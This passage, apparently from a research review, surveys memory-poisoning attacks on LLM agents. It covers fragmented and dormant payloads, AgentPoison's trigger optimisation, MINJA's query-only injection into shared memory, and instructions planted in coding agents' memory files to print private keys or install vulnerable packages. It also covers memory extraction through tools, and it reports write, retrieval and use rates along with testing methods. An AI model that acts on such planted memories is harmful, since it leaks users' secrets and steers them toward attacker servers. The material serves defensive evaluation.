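An attacker can split a payload into several memories, none of which looks dangerous. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, July 2026), a different paper from the May one of the same name, gives an example from software deployment. One record states that a company has two environments, another states that the new one is faster, and a third gives the new one's address, which belongs to the attacker. If the assistant retrieves all three together, it may recommend the attacker's server. A filter that checked unfamiliar addresses could flag the third record.

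The researchers tested three kinds of attack: a single openly harmful record, a set of fragments like these, and a dormant record triggered by a context such as a month-end report. Their benchmark has 1,227 cases checked by hand. In each case, the model answers the same later question with and without the poisoned memory. They ran the cases five times on ten models and three memory designs, and counted how often the answer matched the attacker's target.

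| Defence | Single harmful record | Several fragments | Dormant record |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.37% | 51.73% | 76.72% |
| Consistency check before storage | 4.77% | 22.54% | 27.80% |
| Retrieval that favours reliable sources | 43.70% | 17.04% | 71.79% |

The check before storage works well against a single harmful record but much less well against the other two, because W has only the current session U and the existing store M when it decides whether to keep a record. Whether the record does harm depends on the future question U' and the other records that R will bring back with it, which W does not have at that point.

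Favouring reliable sources has the opposite pattern and helps mainly against fragments, probably because the attack fails if even one of them is missing from the retrieved set. Retrieval also limits the attack when the defence operates before storage. In 38.59% of the fragment cases under such defences, the fragments were stored but not all retrieved. When they were all retrieved, the attack still shaped the answer 83.6% of the time. A tester who asked one question and got a clean answer might therefore only have seen a case where retrieval missed a fragment.

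Every test case for dormant records includes its own trigger, so the 76.72% rate applies only once a trigger has arrived. It doesn't measure how often real users would supply one. Newer models did not do better in general. Of the ten models, GPT-5 had the highest overall rate, at 66.87%, and GPT-4o had the lowest, at 54.67%.

Gao and colleagues also worked out which records caused a bad answer by removing them and asking again. Let r be the answer with all the retrieved records present, r₋ᵢ the answer without record i, and d a measure of how much two answers differ. The influence of one record is

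Δᵢ = d(r, r₋ᵢ)

and the interaction between two records is

Ωᵢⱼ = Δᵢ + Δⱼ − d(r, r₋ᵢⱼ)

where r₋ᵢⱼ is the answer without either of them. Suppose the attack needs both records, and count d as 1 if the answer changes from the attacker's to the correct one. Removing either record corrects the answer, and so does removing both, so Ω = 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. Now suppose the attacker planted two copies of the same record. Removing one copy changes nothing and removing both corrects the answer, so Ω = 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. A tester who deletes suspicious memories one at a time would clear both copies.

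For dormant records, the researchers compared each record's influence in the trigger context and in an ordinary one. Influence averaged 0.414 with the trigger, and the average difference between the two contexts was 0.242. If both averages cover the same cases, the records still had an influence of about 0.17 in ordinary contexts. Some supposedly dormant payloads therefore leave traces that a tester could find without knowing the trigger, though the benchmark's payloads were probably not optimised to avoid leaving them.

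*MemIncept* generates a set of harmless-looking queries that together bias an agent, and *DriftGuard* (2026) cites an attack called MemCollusion that combines harmless fragments into a harmful whole. To check for such attacks, a tester should plant the fragments in separate sessions and from different sources, then ask several differently worded questions that need all of them. The test harness should log which records the assistant retrieves for each question, because otherwise the tester cannot distinguish an assistant that resisted the attack from one that never retrieved all the fragments.

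### Slow drift

Some attacks have no trigger. *MemoryGraft* (2025) reports that one such attack caused lasting changes in behaviour. According to *MemAudit* (2026), the attack plants records of past tasks that appear to have gone well, and the agent imitates them. Each action may look like a small variation on normal work, so a tester who examines actions one at a time may not find an obvious failure.

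Drift can also happen without an attacker. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) studied how harmless memories from earlier tasks affect safety in later, unrelated ones. In their method, the tester asks a fixed set of probe questions after different amounts of memory have built up. Because the questions stay the same, any change in the results must come from the memory, apart from the model's ordinary randomness. They tested eight memory designs this way in office-assistant tasks.

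A test for deliberate drift should use this method with a second account for comparison. The second account needs the same number of harmless memories as the first, because if it were empty, the tester could mistake the ordinary effect of a fuller memory for the attacker's work.

A researcher at the University of Regina and Hadis Karimipour of the University of Calgary studied change over time in 2,614 simulated multi-step attacks, according to an article that Stuff republished from The Conversation. The four types of attack were chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggers and slow drift. Backdoor triggers and slow drift could escape evaluations that judged each step separately, and their effects appeared only in later interactions.

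In some attacks, the agent's behaviour also looked worrying, then less so, before the attack fully developed. A tester who sees suspicious behaviour fade should therefore keep the test running. The article gives neither success rates nor the number of simulations that crossed from one session into another. It supports running longer tests but doesn't help a tester decide how long they should be.

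### Why a clean sample cannot rule out a trigger

Suppose a tester has an account that may contain a dormant payload and does not know its trigger. The tester runs a large number of ordinary conversations and nothing goes wrong. Let q be the share of conversations in which the payload would take effect. The chance that all n conversations are clean is

(1 − q)ⁿ

This chance stays above 5% until q reaches roughly 3/n. After 300 clean conversations, the tester can say with 95% confidence only that q is below about 1%. If q is close to 1%, a user who has ten conversations a day could still set off the payload about once every ten days.

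This calculation is optimistic because it assumes that the test conversations resemble users' conversations. Many people ask about tax for only a few weeks a year, and a sample of chats from July may contain almost no such questions. With a fixed phrase, q can be zero in the test but as high as the attacker likes in practice, because the attacker can send the phrase to the victim. More sampling won't solve that problem, and no number of clean answers can prove that there is no payload.

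A tester can improve the chance of finding a trigger by covering the subjects an attacker would most want, such as money, health and passwords, instead of sampling at random. This approach still finds only the triggers somebody has thought of.

Inspecting the memory store avoids much of the difficulty, because the store is the only route from an earlier session to a later one. If the store is the same after the assistant reads a hostile page as after it reads a clean copy, the assistant will have the same distribution of answers to every possible question, so no later message can trigger an attack from that page. The tester can therefore look for anything the hostile page added to the store, instead of guessing what the user will say next month.

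The argument holds only if the tester examines the whole store, including search indexes, memory files and any summary that a background process writes later. Piet and colleagues note that some memory designs don't let users inspect what the system has stored. A developer testing its own product can read the database, but an outside tester may see only what users see.

Two runs with the same clean page may also produce different entries, so the tester has to repeat both versions and look for entries that come from the hostile text. Three hundred attempts without such an entry would put the write rate below about 1% for the payloads tested.

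Reading the store is less conclusive when the tester doesn't know what the attacker planted. A conditional entry is not suspicious in itself, since a user may want grams in recipes and ounces everywhere else. Fragments of an attack look innocent on their own, and a record that slowly shifts the chatbot's behaviour may look like an account of good work. *DriftGuard* therefore measures how much each retrieved memory contributes to a change in behaviour, rather than relying on suspicious wording. *MemAudit* applies a similar causal analysis after the fact and also searches the store for structural anomalies.

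Causal methods of this kind measure a memory's influence on the answer to a particular question, so they can still miss a dormant payload if nobody asks the question that triggers it. Testers can take some of those questions from the memory entries. If an entry mentions tax returns, the tester can ask about a tax return using invented figures, monitor outgoing mail, and then repeat the session with that entry deleted.

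## What the attacker is assumed to be able to reach

An attack success rate means little without a description of what the attacker could do. If researchers type a false entry straight into the memory store, every write succeeds, and the experiment measures only what happens afterwards. An attacker who can only send an email first needs the assistant to read it and save the false information. Two papers could both report an 80% success rate under these different assumptions, even though the risk to users would be very different.

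Attackers differ in which part of the memory cycle they control: the store M, the user's request q or the outside material d. The strongest attacker edits M directly. The second strongest supplies q, but only in their own sessions, so they need a store that the victim also uses. The third has placed text in a memory file before the victim's session starts. The weakest controls only part of d. This order is rough because the third attacker has direct access to part of M, although getting text into a memory file may take only a pull request (a proposed change to a shared software project).

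### Writing directly to the store

*AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) assumes the attacker has the most access. The attacker could add records to the agent's store, knew the embedding model that handles retrieval, and could put a trigger phrase into the victim's later request. The agents looked up similar past cases and imitated them, so each planted record presented a harmful action as the solution to a past case.

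The attack depends on the choice of trigger. Let E be the embedding model, q ⊕ x a request q with the trigger x added, cₙ the centre of the nth cluster of ordinary requests, and Ē(x) the average embedding of requests that contain x. A program searches for an x that minimises

λ · mean|E(q ⊕ x) − Ē(x)| − mean|E(q ⊕ x) − cₙ|

The first term is small when all requests with the trigger land close together, and the second is large when they land far from ordinary requests. λ sets the balance between the two terms. The planted records contain the same trigger, so they lie in the same otherwise empty region, and a triggered request retrieves them. Requests without the trigger land elsewhere and get normal answers. The search also keeps the trigger readable and favours triggers that make the harmful action likely.

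Chen and colleagues planted 20 records among a driving agent's 23,000 stored experiences, 4 among a question-answering agent's 10,000 passages and 2 among a health-records agent's 700 records. On average, the agent retrieved only poisoned records in 81.2% of triggered tests, and the final harm, such as a collision, occurred in 62.6%. The average attack success rate in the abstract, above 80%, matches the retrieval figure, not the rate of final harm.

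Even the 62.6% figure is uncertain, because some of the harm counted may have come from the agent's ordinary errors. In one set-up, the health-records agent, running on Llama 3, took the attacker's action in only 7.7% of the cases where retrieval had succeeded, yet the paper counts final harm in 68.9% of tests. The paper doesn't report how often harm occurred without an attack, and that agent handled only 32.8% of ordinary requests correctly.

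*AgentPoison* is good evidence about retrieval once an attacker controls the memory store, but it does not estimate how often a web page could get a malicious record saved there. Chen and colleagues suggest that direct access to the store is realistic when an outside company hosts the memory or when the agent relies on an unverified source such as Wikipedia.

### Asking ordinary questions of a shared memory

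*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) drops the assumption that the attacker can access the memory store directly. In its attack, MINJA, the attacker is a regular user who asks questions and reads the answers. The victim is another user of the same agent, and the two share one memory.

Suppose hospital staff share an agent that looks up patient data, and an attacker wants questions about patient A to return patient B's data.

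1. The attacker asks a normal question about A and adds a claim that links A to B.
2. The agent accepts the claim, includes the link in its reasoning, and saves the question and the reasoning together as an example.
3. The attacker repeats this with less and less of the added claim. The agent increasingly copies its own earlier examples, so it keeps making the link.
4. A doctor later asks about A. The agent retrieves the saved examples, imitates them and returns B's data.

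Dong and colleagues tested shopping, health-records and general question-answering agents that ran on GPT-4 or GPT-4o. For each set-up they used nine pairs of a victim term and a target term, and mixed 10 or 15 attack questions with 30 or 50 harmless ones. The agents produced the attacker's reasoning for 98.2% of attack questions, the paper's measure of successful injection. They then produced it for 76.8% of the victims' later questions, with rates from 57.0% on MIMIC-III, a hospital database, to 98.9% for the shopping agent on GPT-4o.

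In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (January 2026), Sunil, Sinha and colleagues called these conditions idealised because the memory held so little beforehand. They repeated the health-records attack with 50 wordings of the added claim. Of the six correct records in the table, four were general and two were about the victim.

| Memory before the attack | Attack questions | Records retrieved | Success, GPT-4o-mini | Success, Llama 3.1 8B |
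|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 2 | 3 | 62% | 52.94% |
| Six correct records | 2 | 3 | 6.67% | 0% |
| Six correct records | 4 | 5 | 20% | 13.33% |
| Six correct records | 4 | 10 | 38% | 27.27% |

The agent puts only a few records in its context window, so correct records about the same patient can displace the poisoned ones. When the agent retrieves more records, some of the poisoned ones get back in.

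The criticism is fair, but Sunil and colleagues also weakened the attacker. They tested only one pair of patients and used two to four attack questions, while Dong and colleagues had used up to 15. Their agent compared questions by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another, while the original agents compared meanings. The drop from 62% to 6.67% shows that two relevant records can defeat a small attack, but a more persistent attacker might still succeed.

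Dong and colleagues' own results partly support the criticism. When they raised the number of harmless questions from 25 to 100, the attack's success rate on MIMIC-III fell from 68.9% to 31.1%. The drop was smaller on a second hospital database (95.6% to 88.9%) and on the shopping agent (98.9% to 97.8%). They suggest that the poisoned records are harder to retrieve on MIMIC-III because its questions are short and similar across patients.

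Sunil and colleagues expect the attack to become very hard in a real hospital with millions of records. They did not test this, and *AgentPoison* worked against 23,000 stored experiences, though it assumed an attacker with much stronger access. The number of correct records that resemble the victim's question probably matters more than the size of the store. A tester should therefore fill the memory with correct entries on the subject under attack and vary how many the system retrieves. A test on an empty account would overstate how well this kind of attack works.

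MINJA's success rates apply only where users share a memory. Dong and colleagues say that this is common in agent frameworks, and that an attacker could hijack an account where memory is not shared. They also cite a data-sharing setting in ChatGPT, but do not show that ChatGPT retrieves one user's memories in another user's chats.

### A payload already in a memory file

In *Bad Memory*, researchers planted payloads in the files of a fictional software engineer and then gave coding agents ordinary tasks. They tested Claude Code with two Claude models and OpenAI's Codex with two GPT models. The first payload was an instruction to add code that reads and prints the user's private key, a secret file that gives access to other computers. The second was an instruction to install an old software package with known vulnerabilities, and the third was to recommend a particular credit card. The table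 gives the share of ten trials in which the agent complied.

| Model | Prints the private key | Installs the vulnerable package | Recommends the card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80% | 100% | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 90% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 30% | 0% | 40% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 80% | 100% |

Each payload was in a different file, so the columns don't show which goal is easiest. With ten trials, a result of 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to about 26%. GPT-5.2 installed the package in 0% of trials, but it accepted the instruction, copied it into AGENTS.md, the most trusted file in the workspace, and told the user to install the package.

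The researchers also ran longer sequences, with a harmless session between two tests of the same payload. Haiku's compliance with the private-key instruction rose from 60% in the first test to 100% in the second. In the first test it had written the key-reading code into the project, and in the second it treated that code as the project's normal style. Opus refused both times but left the instruction in the file in all ten sequences, so a user who later switched to a weaker model would still have the payload. The two Codex models usually deleted the instruction and wrote a security rule in its place.

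Newer models have not removed the problem. In *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files*, Santos de Moura and Güler (2026) planted instructions in the agents' memory files to leave out security checks, then gave the agents 36 programming tasks. Claude Code, running Sonnet 5.5, mentioned the file's influence in about two thirds of its final messages. OpenCode, another coding agent, running two other models, mentioned it almost only in its reasoning, which the developer may never read. Some agents flagged the file as an attack and still wrote vulnerable code.

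In both studies, the researchers planted the payload themselves. The results help developers decide how much an agent should trust its memory files, but they don't show how often an attacker's attempt to write a payload to memory would succeed.

### Only what the assistant happens to read

The weakest attacker can only write a web page, email or document and wait for the chatbot to read it. In *MemoryDojo* (2026), for example, attackers cannot change the system prompt, the user's requests, the memory code or later tool results. In *Trojan Hippo*, the attacker can only email the user.

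Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, built a benchmark called MPBench for attackers of this kind. They distinguish four channels through which an agent writes to memory:

- **Explicit instruction:** text in the context tells the agent to save something, and it does.
- **Standing policy:** the system prompt tells the agent to save useful information, and the agent judges what qualifies.
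- **Compaction:** the agent condenses a long conversation into memory, for example when the context window is full.
- **Experience:** the agent turns a completed task into a reusable procedure.

MPBench has 3,240 test cases, each with one payload hidden in material that the agent handles during a task. Dash and colleagues ran them on two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, both using the language model GPT-OSS-120B. After the first session, a second language model checked the memory store for the payload or a paraphrase. They then asked the agent a related question in a follow-up session.

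Other work in this field calls the paper's "attack success rate" a write rate. The paper's "retrieval success rate" is the share of successful writes after which the follow-up answer reflected the payload, so it measures both retrieval and use. Multiplying the two rates gives later reach, the share of all cases in which the attack affected the follow-up session.

| Attack class | OpenClaw: written | OpenClaw: later reach | Hermes: written | Hermes: later reach |
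|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct command to save | 18.25% | 8.1% | 42.67% | 36.8% |
| Command that waits for a common reply | 67.89% | 9.4% | 76.00% | 70.5% |
| Repetition, so that compaction keeps the claim | 45.10% | 5.1% | 85.17% | 59.5% |
| False fact that fits the saving policy | 8.33% | 0.5% | 64.50% | 27.2% |
| Invented record of a past success | 31.67% | 3.7% | 73.33% | 26.0% |
| Harmful step in a learned procedure | not applicable | not applicable | 58.33% | 36.0% |

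The unweighted average of later reach is about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for Hermes. Both use the same model, so the difference must come from the harness. Hermes saves more readily and condenses its memory after only 2,200 characters. It also loads saved memories into the system prompt at the start of each session, while OpenClaw retrieves them only when the agent calls a search tool.

Which attacks work best also depends on the agent. A false fact with no command in it almost never worked on OpenClaw but reached more than a quarter of follow-up sessions on Hermes. A tester who reused one product's most successful payloads on another could miss the second product's main weakness. However, MPBench covers only one model, and in some cases the researchers gave the agent the payload directly, labelled as external data, instead of making the agent fetch it.

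### Why two coding agents seemed hard to poison

*Bad Memory* also reports that it was difficult to make Claude Code and Codex overwrite their own memory files by showing them untrusted content. In the same month, *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) reported that office assistants stored a hostile email or calendar invitation in about 98% of attempts. Pulipaka and colleagues also got some chat assistants to store false memories almost every time, using sleeper memory poisoning.

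Much of this apparent conflict comes from differences between the memory systems. Torres and colleagues tested five designs in a set-up where the assistant processes each email as it arrives and writes the result to memory. Most designs stored the payload every time, but Mem0 and ExpeL transform the text before saving it and sometimes lost the payload. An attacker hardly needs to persuade a system like this to save anything, so the 98% mainly reflects a policy of saving nearly everything. Claude Code and Codex, by contrast, have to decide to edit a file before anything is saved.

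The models also differed. Torres and colleagues used small or inexpensive ones, such as GPT-5.4-mini and Llama 3.1 8B, while *Bad Memory* included Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. But the write rate in the office assistants was about the same whichever model they used, so a stronger model might not have lowered it much. MPBench is better evidence that the harness matters, because it kept the model fixed and still found write rates of 8.33% and 64.50% for the same class of false fact.

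The attacker's goal could also matter. In one of Torres and colleagues' examples, an email claims that a coworker has a new address, something an assistant ought to remember. A request to change an agent's standing instructions looks more suspicious. *Bad Memory* doesn't describe what its unsuccessful attacks were meant to write, so readers can't check how much of the difference this explains.

How much effort an attack takes is the largest unknown. *Bad Memory* bases its claim of difficulty on preliminary attempts that, according to a footnote, "do not trivially succeed". The paper doesn't report the number of attempts or a success rate, and it describes no adaptive attack. Rehberger's first attempts to write to ChatGPT's memory through browsing also failed, but some later ones succeeded. Cisco's attack on Claude Code reached memory through a software package, without having to persuade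 the model.

The two findings are therefore compatible, and *Bad Memory* is not evidence of a low write rate for coding agents. To measure that rate, researchers would have to give Claude Code, Codex and an office assistant the same payloads, allow the same number of revisions for each, and count the writes. Running one model in several harnesses would then separate the model's resistance from the memory system's.

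After an attacker writes to memory, the assistant must still retrieve the entry, and the payload must change its behaviour. In Torres and colleagues' tests, the retrieval rate averaged around 94% with GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash but fell as low as 57% in one combination with a weaker model. The payload changed the assistant's behaviour about 60% of the time on average.

### What the attacker knows

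An attacker's knowledge of the system prompt, the memory code and the models is separate from their access to the product. They may know exactly how its memory works and still be able to reach it only by email.

*InjecMEM* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who gets one interaction with the agent, either by typing a prompt or by sending it through a compromised tool, and cannot read or edit the memory store. The attacker knows nothing about the embedding model or the memory code, but has full access to the language model's weights.

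The planted text has two parts. One contains so many common terms from a subject, such as health, that the memory system files it under that subject. The other is a short string that a program has optimised against the model's weights to force a chosen answer. The program tries the string at many positions in many long prompts, because the attacker can't predict which other memories will surround it.

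On a memory system called MemoryOS, the attack reached retrieval rates of up to 35.4% and success rates of up to 76.6%. The success rate must count only cases in which the system retrieved the planted record, since the attack cannot succeed without retrieval. The attack therefore succeeded on at most about 27% of questions on the target subject (35.4% × 76.6%). That is still a lot for one interaction, but the result depends on knowing the model's weights. A string optimised for one model also worked on larger and fine-tuned versions from the same family, but rarely on other families. Products built on open-weight models are therefore more exposed to this method than products built on models whose weights are secret.

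| Source | What the attacker can reach | What the attacker knows |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | The store and the wording of the victim's request | The embedding model in full |
| Dong and colleagues | Their own questions to a shared memory | The agent's answers and a term the victim will use |
| *Bad Memory* | A memory file | The layout of the workspace |
| Tian and colleagues | One prompt or compromised tool | The language model's weights |
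| Torres and colleagues | Emails and calendar invitations | Public information or, for an insider, details of the workplace |
| Dash and colleagues | Content the agent reads | Public documentation |

A tester should give the simulated attacker only the access a real one would have, but assume the attacker knows a lot about how the product works. Rehberger got ChatGPT to print what appeared to be its system prompt, and anyone can read the code of an open-source memory system. A product that resists only attackers who know nothing about it may fail as soon as somebody publishes such details.

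### Getting memories out

An attacker may want to read memories instead of planting them. *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (2025) describes an attack called MEXTRA, which uses prompts to make an agent reveal stored records. Such a prompt generally has to steer retrieval towards the records the attacker wants and get the model to repeat them. The agents in that study did not separate users, so several people could share a session and the memory kept records from all of them. The paper notes that giving each user and session a separate memory would limit the attack.

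Separation does not protect a user whose own assistant sends the data out. *Isolated but Exposed* (2026) describes SPORE, an attack that extracts memories through the agent's external tools. It persists in memory across sessions and retrieves different records in each new one. The attack recovered up to 80.0% of records with no limit on how often the user triggered it, and 47.0% with 20 triggers. The researchers also linked stolen records to individual users through OAuth 2.1, a standard that lets a person authorise one service to use another.

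Separation between accounts and extraction through tools require different tests. To check separation, a tester can store an unusual invented fact in one account and try to obtain it from another, using both direct questions and ordinary ones on the same subject. The tester should repeat this wherever the product lets people share a workspace. To check for extraction through tools, the tester needs only one account, with invented secrets in its memory and a hostile tool connected. Any leaked secrets will be in the data that the tool receives, even if the chat looks normal.

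### Deleted memories that remain

Deletion has received much less attention than poisoning or extraction, but it matters for both. A user who finds a planted entry needs to remove it, and a user who deletes private information expects that nobody can extract it afterward.

One piece of information can exist in several places. MemoryOS, as Tian and colleagues describe it, can file the same exchange under more than one topic, summarizes each topic, and keeps a separate long-term profile of the user. Deleting the original exchange might leave its content in a summary or in the profile.

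*Bad Memory* gives two examples of payloads that would survive deletion of the original instruction. GPT-5.2 copied the package instruction into AGENTS.md, so removing the original line would no longer have been enough. Haiku wrote the key-reading code into the project, so deleting the instruction from memory would have left the code in place, and that code had already made the agent more willing to write it again.

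Deletion has worked if the assistant answers every later request as if it had never stored the entry. A tester can check this approximately by planting an invented fact, deleting it through the product's controls, and asking about it directly and indirectly. The tester should ask the same questions on an account that never held the fact, and compare the answers. The tester should ask again after any background process has run, because a process that rereads old chats could restore the memory. If the agent edits files, the tester also has to search the project for anything it wrote while the memory existed.

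## Measuring writing, retrieval and use separately

A single overall attack success rate can hide what needs fixing. Pulipaka and colleagues attacked GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with documents meant to change what the assistant says in a later, related conversation. Their figures imply an overall success rate of about 40% for each model, but the models failed at different stages. GPT-5.4 stored nearly every false memory, though fewer than half affected its later answers. Claude stored about two thirds and relied on most of the false memories it had in context. Stricter rules for what gets stored would help GPT-5.4 most, while Claude also needs to rely less readily on its memories.

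### Three rates and their denominators

Suppose a tester makes 100 attempts to plant a memory. The assistant stores 80 of the payloads, brings 60 of those back into context in a later session, and acts on 30.

| Rate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Write rate | Stored ÷ attempted | 80 ÷ 100 = 80% |
| Retrieval rate | Retrieved ÷ stored | 60 ÷ 80 = 75% |
| Use rate | Acted on ÷ retrieved | 30 ÷ 60 = 50% |
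| Later reach | Acted on ÷ attempted | 30 ÷ 100 = 30% |

Multiplying the first three rates gives the fourth, because the 80s and the 60s cancel. In general, with the bar meaning "given",

P(stored, retrieved and used) = P(stored) × P(retrieved | stored) × P(used | stored and retrieved)

The equation is exact if all three rates come from the same attempts.

The tester also has to decide what counts as stored. Memory writers summarise and reword, so requiring an exact copy is too strict. *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) counts a write as successful if information that serves the attacker's objective survives in memory. Pulipaka and colleagues similarly require the stored memory to match the attacker's meaning, so an unrelated memory saved from the same document doesn't count.

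*MemoryDojo* also separates these stages, but papers use similar names for rates with different denominators:

| Source | Name of the rate | What it counts | Out of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulipaka and colleagues | Adversarial usage rate | Sessions in which the memory affects behaviour | Sessions with the memory in context |
| Dash and colleagues | Attack success rate | Payloads stored | All test cases |
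| Dash and colleagues | Retrieval success rate | Follow-up answers that reflect the payload | Cases with a successful write |
| Tian and colleagues | Joint attack success rate | Questions with both retrieval and the attacker's answer | All questions on the target topic |

*MIND* (2026), a paper about a defence, measures retrieval as the share of individual retrieval operations that return the poisoned entry. If an assistant searches its memory ten times in a session and finds the entry once, the rate is 10%, whereas a per-session rate would be 100%. The paper's end-to-end rate counts every wrong final answer as a successful attack, including answers the attacker did not choose. A model that often makes mistakes would therefore look vulnerable even if nobody attacked it.

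### 700 attempts to plant a memory

In Pulipaka and colleagues' attack, sleeper memory poisoning, the attacker controls only a document and never sees the user's memory or the later conversation. The researchers built 700 pairs, each with a document and a false memory for the assistant to store. The documents came from 15 sources, including news articles, court decisions, emails and computer code, and each had a realistic user question to go with it. In 500 pairs, the goal was to change what the assistant says, for example through an invented brand preference, political belief or medical condition. In the other 200, the goal was to make it take an action, such as sending private data to an outsider or weakening a security setting. Half of the tests started with harmless memories already stored.

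The tests covered six models and two memory designs. In one design the model saves memories with its own tool, and in the other a separate manager saves them. The manager receives the user's request and the model's reply but not the document, so the payload must first get the model to repeat the false claim in its reply.

The simple attack hides the false memory in an invented user review at the end of the document. The optimised attack uses a template that can carry any false memory. A program repeatedly revised this template against a small model, GLM-4.7-Flash. The best version was then chosen using two Claude models older than Sonnet 4.6. None of the six models under test was used in either step. The table gives the write rates without any added defence, as percentages.

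| Goal | Who saves | Attack | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Kimi K2.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Model | Simple | 3.0 | 4.2 | 0.0 | 62.4 | 62.8 | 79.0 |
| Behaviour | Model | Optimised | 99.4 | 99.8 | 64.2 | 88.6 | 95.0 | 96.2 |
| Behaviour | Manager | Simple | 2.2 | 2.6 | 0.2 | 3.8 | 2.0 | 5.4 |
| Behaviour | Manager | Optimised | 80.4 | 75.0 | 13.6 | 54.2 | 78.8 | 86.4 |
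| Action | Model | Simple | 3.0 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 37.0 | 42.5 | 59.5 |
| Action | Model | Optimised | 97.0 | 91.5 | 6.5 | 67.0 | 81.0 | 88.5 |
| Action | Manager | Simple | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 5.0 |
| Action | Manager | Optimised | 61.5 | 46.5 | 5.5 | 59.0 | 65.0 | 82.5 |

A tester who tried only the simple attack on models that save their own memories would have ranked GPT-5.5 among the safest, with a write rate of 4.2% on behaviour goals. With the optimised attack, its rate was 99.8%, the highest of the six models tested. A low write rate against one fixed payload is therefore weak evidence of a product's resistance to an attacker who revises it.

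Claude's 6.5% on action goals deserves similar caution. The program that revised the template tested it on 125 separate pairs, all with behaviour goals, and never against Sonnet 4.6. An attack revised for that model and for action goals might succeed more often.

When Claude did not store a payload, it often told the user why. It explicitly refused in 41.9% of such cases on behaviour goals and 61.2% on action goals when it controlled the memory tool. The other models mostly ignored the payload without comment, which protects the memory store equally well but doesn't warn the user that the document is hostile.

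Harmless memories already in the store made little difference to most write rates, although they did affect retrieval in Sunil and colleagues' hospital agent. The main exception was Gemini with a separate manager on behaviour goals. Its write rate, averaged over the two attacks, was 19.0% with an empty store and 39.0% with existing memories. The researchers could not isolate the cause.

### Retrieval and use in later sessions

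For the later stages, Pulipaka and colleagues ran 400 follow-up sessions with each model, 200 for each type of goal. None of the sessions still contained the original document. Half were about a subject related to the planted memory, and half were not.

The behaviour sessions were conversations of three to six turns. A second model checked that the user's questions in the related sessions didn't reveal the attacker's goal. The unrelated sessions began with questions from real chatbot users. For action goals, an agent worked in a simulated workspace with files and tools. The researchers created the unrelated cases by giving the agent the task and files from another workspace while leaving the poisoned memory in place.

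In the main results, a language model chooses which memories to retrieve. To measure use, the researchers put the planted memory in context in every session, whether or not that model would have chosen it.

| Goal and later session | GPT-5.5: retrieved | GPT-5.5: used | Claude Sonnet 4.6: retrieved | Claude Sonnet 4.6: used | All six: retrieved | All six: used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour, related | 92% | 54% | 91% | 69% | 90–95% | 42–85% |
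| Behaviour, unrelated | 6% | 0% | 6% | 2% | 3–8% | 0–6% |
| Action, related | 96% | 79% | 94% | 60% | 94–98% | 60–89% |
| Action, unrelated | 13% | 13% | 14% | 6% | 13–18% | 6–17% |

Both rates fall steeply when the later request is unrelated to the planted memory. The researchers suggest that a related memory does more harm because it looks like useful context. The model can follow a false preference or workflow rule and still appear to be doing what the user asked. An invented medical condition can pass for a real constraint on the advice.

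The drop in retrieval depends on the retrieval method. The researchers also tested embedding search, which always returns a fixed number of the closest matches, on stores of 40 to 60 memories. With 15 matches, it retrieved 34–44% of behaviour memories in unrelated sessions, and with five it retrieved 3–6%. For action goals, it retrieved the planted memory in 98–99% of unrelated sessions even with five matches. The researchers attribute this to the fact that requests to an agent resemble the planted instructions, since both describe operations on files and systems. A design that loads every memory into context always includes the planted one.

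A low retrieval rate in unrelated sessions applies only to the retrieval method tested, and it doesn't measure what happens when a related subject comes up.

### Multiplying the rates

The three rates give an estimate of how often an attack gets all the way through. For related action goals, with models that save their own memories, the results are:

GPT-5.5: 0.915 × 0.96 × 0.79 ≈ 0.69

Claude Sonnet 4.6: 0.065 × 0.94 × 0.60 ≈ 0.04

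Nearly all of Claude's advantage comes from the first number. If an attacker gets the entry into memory some other way, as Cisco's researchers did with Claude Code, the estimate for Claude becomes 0.94 × 0.60, or about 56%, which a developer could not infer from an overall score of 4%.

The overall score also depends on how many later sessions relate to the planted memory. For unrelated action goals, the estimate for GPT-5.5 is 0.915 × 0.13 × 0.13, or about 1.5%. The average later reach per session is about 35% if half of a user's later sessions relate to the planted memory, but about 8% if one in ten does. A tester could report either number for the same product and attack, so an overall score needs a description of the later sessions.

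Pulipaka and colleagues also report "fully coupled" rates, which count an attempt as a success only if it passes all three stages. These rates are for a single attack, with the language model choosing the memories. The behaviour range must refer to models that save their own memories, because Claude stored only 13.6% of the payloads with a separate manager. The comparison assumes the same for action goals.

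| Goal and later session | Product of the three rates, six models | Coupled rate, six models |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour, related | 39–78% | 41.0–73.9% |
| Action, related | 4–79% | 3.0–66.0% |
| Behaviour, unrelated | 0–0.4% | 0.0–1.0% |
| Action, unrelated | 0.1–1.8% | 0.0–5.0% |

The two methods give broadly similar results, but not for every model. For GPT-5.4 on related action goals, the product is 79%. No model's coupled rate exceeded 66.0%, so the product is at least 13 points above GPT-5.4's coupled rate. Each figure comes from about 100 sessions, so sampling error might account for much of that gap.

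Multiplying average rates can also mislead because the payloads an assistant stores most often may not be the ones it uses most often. Suppose half of the payloads have a 100% write rate and a 20% use rate, the other half have a 20% write rate and a 100% use rate, and retrieval never fails. The average write and use rates are both 60%, and multiplying them gives a later reach of 36%. The true figure is 20%, because each half of the payloads gets through 20% of the time.

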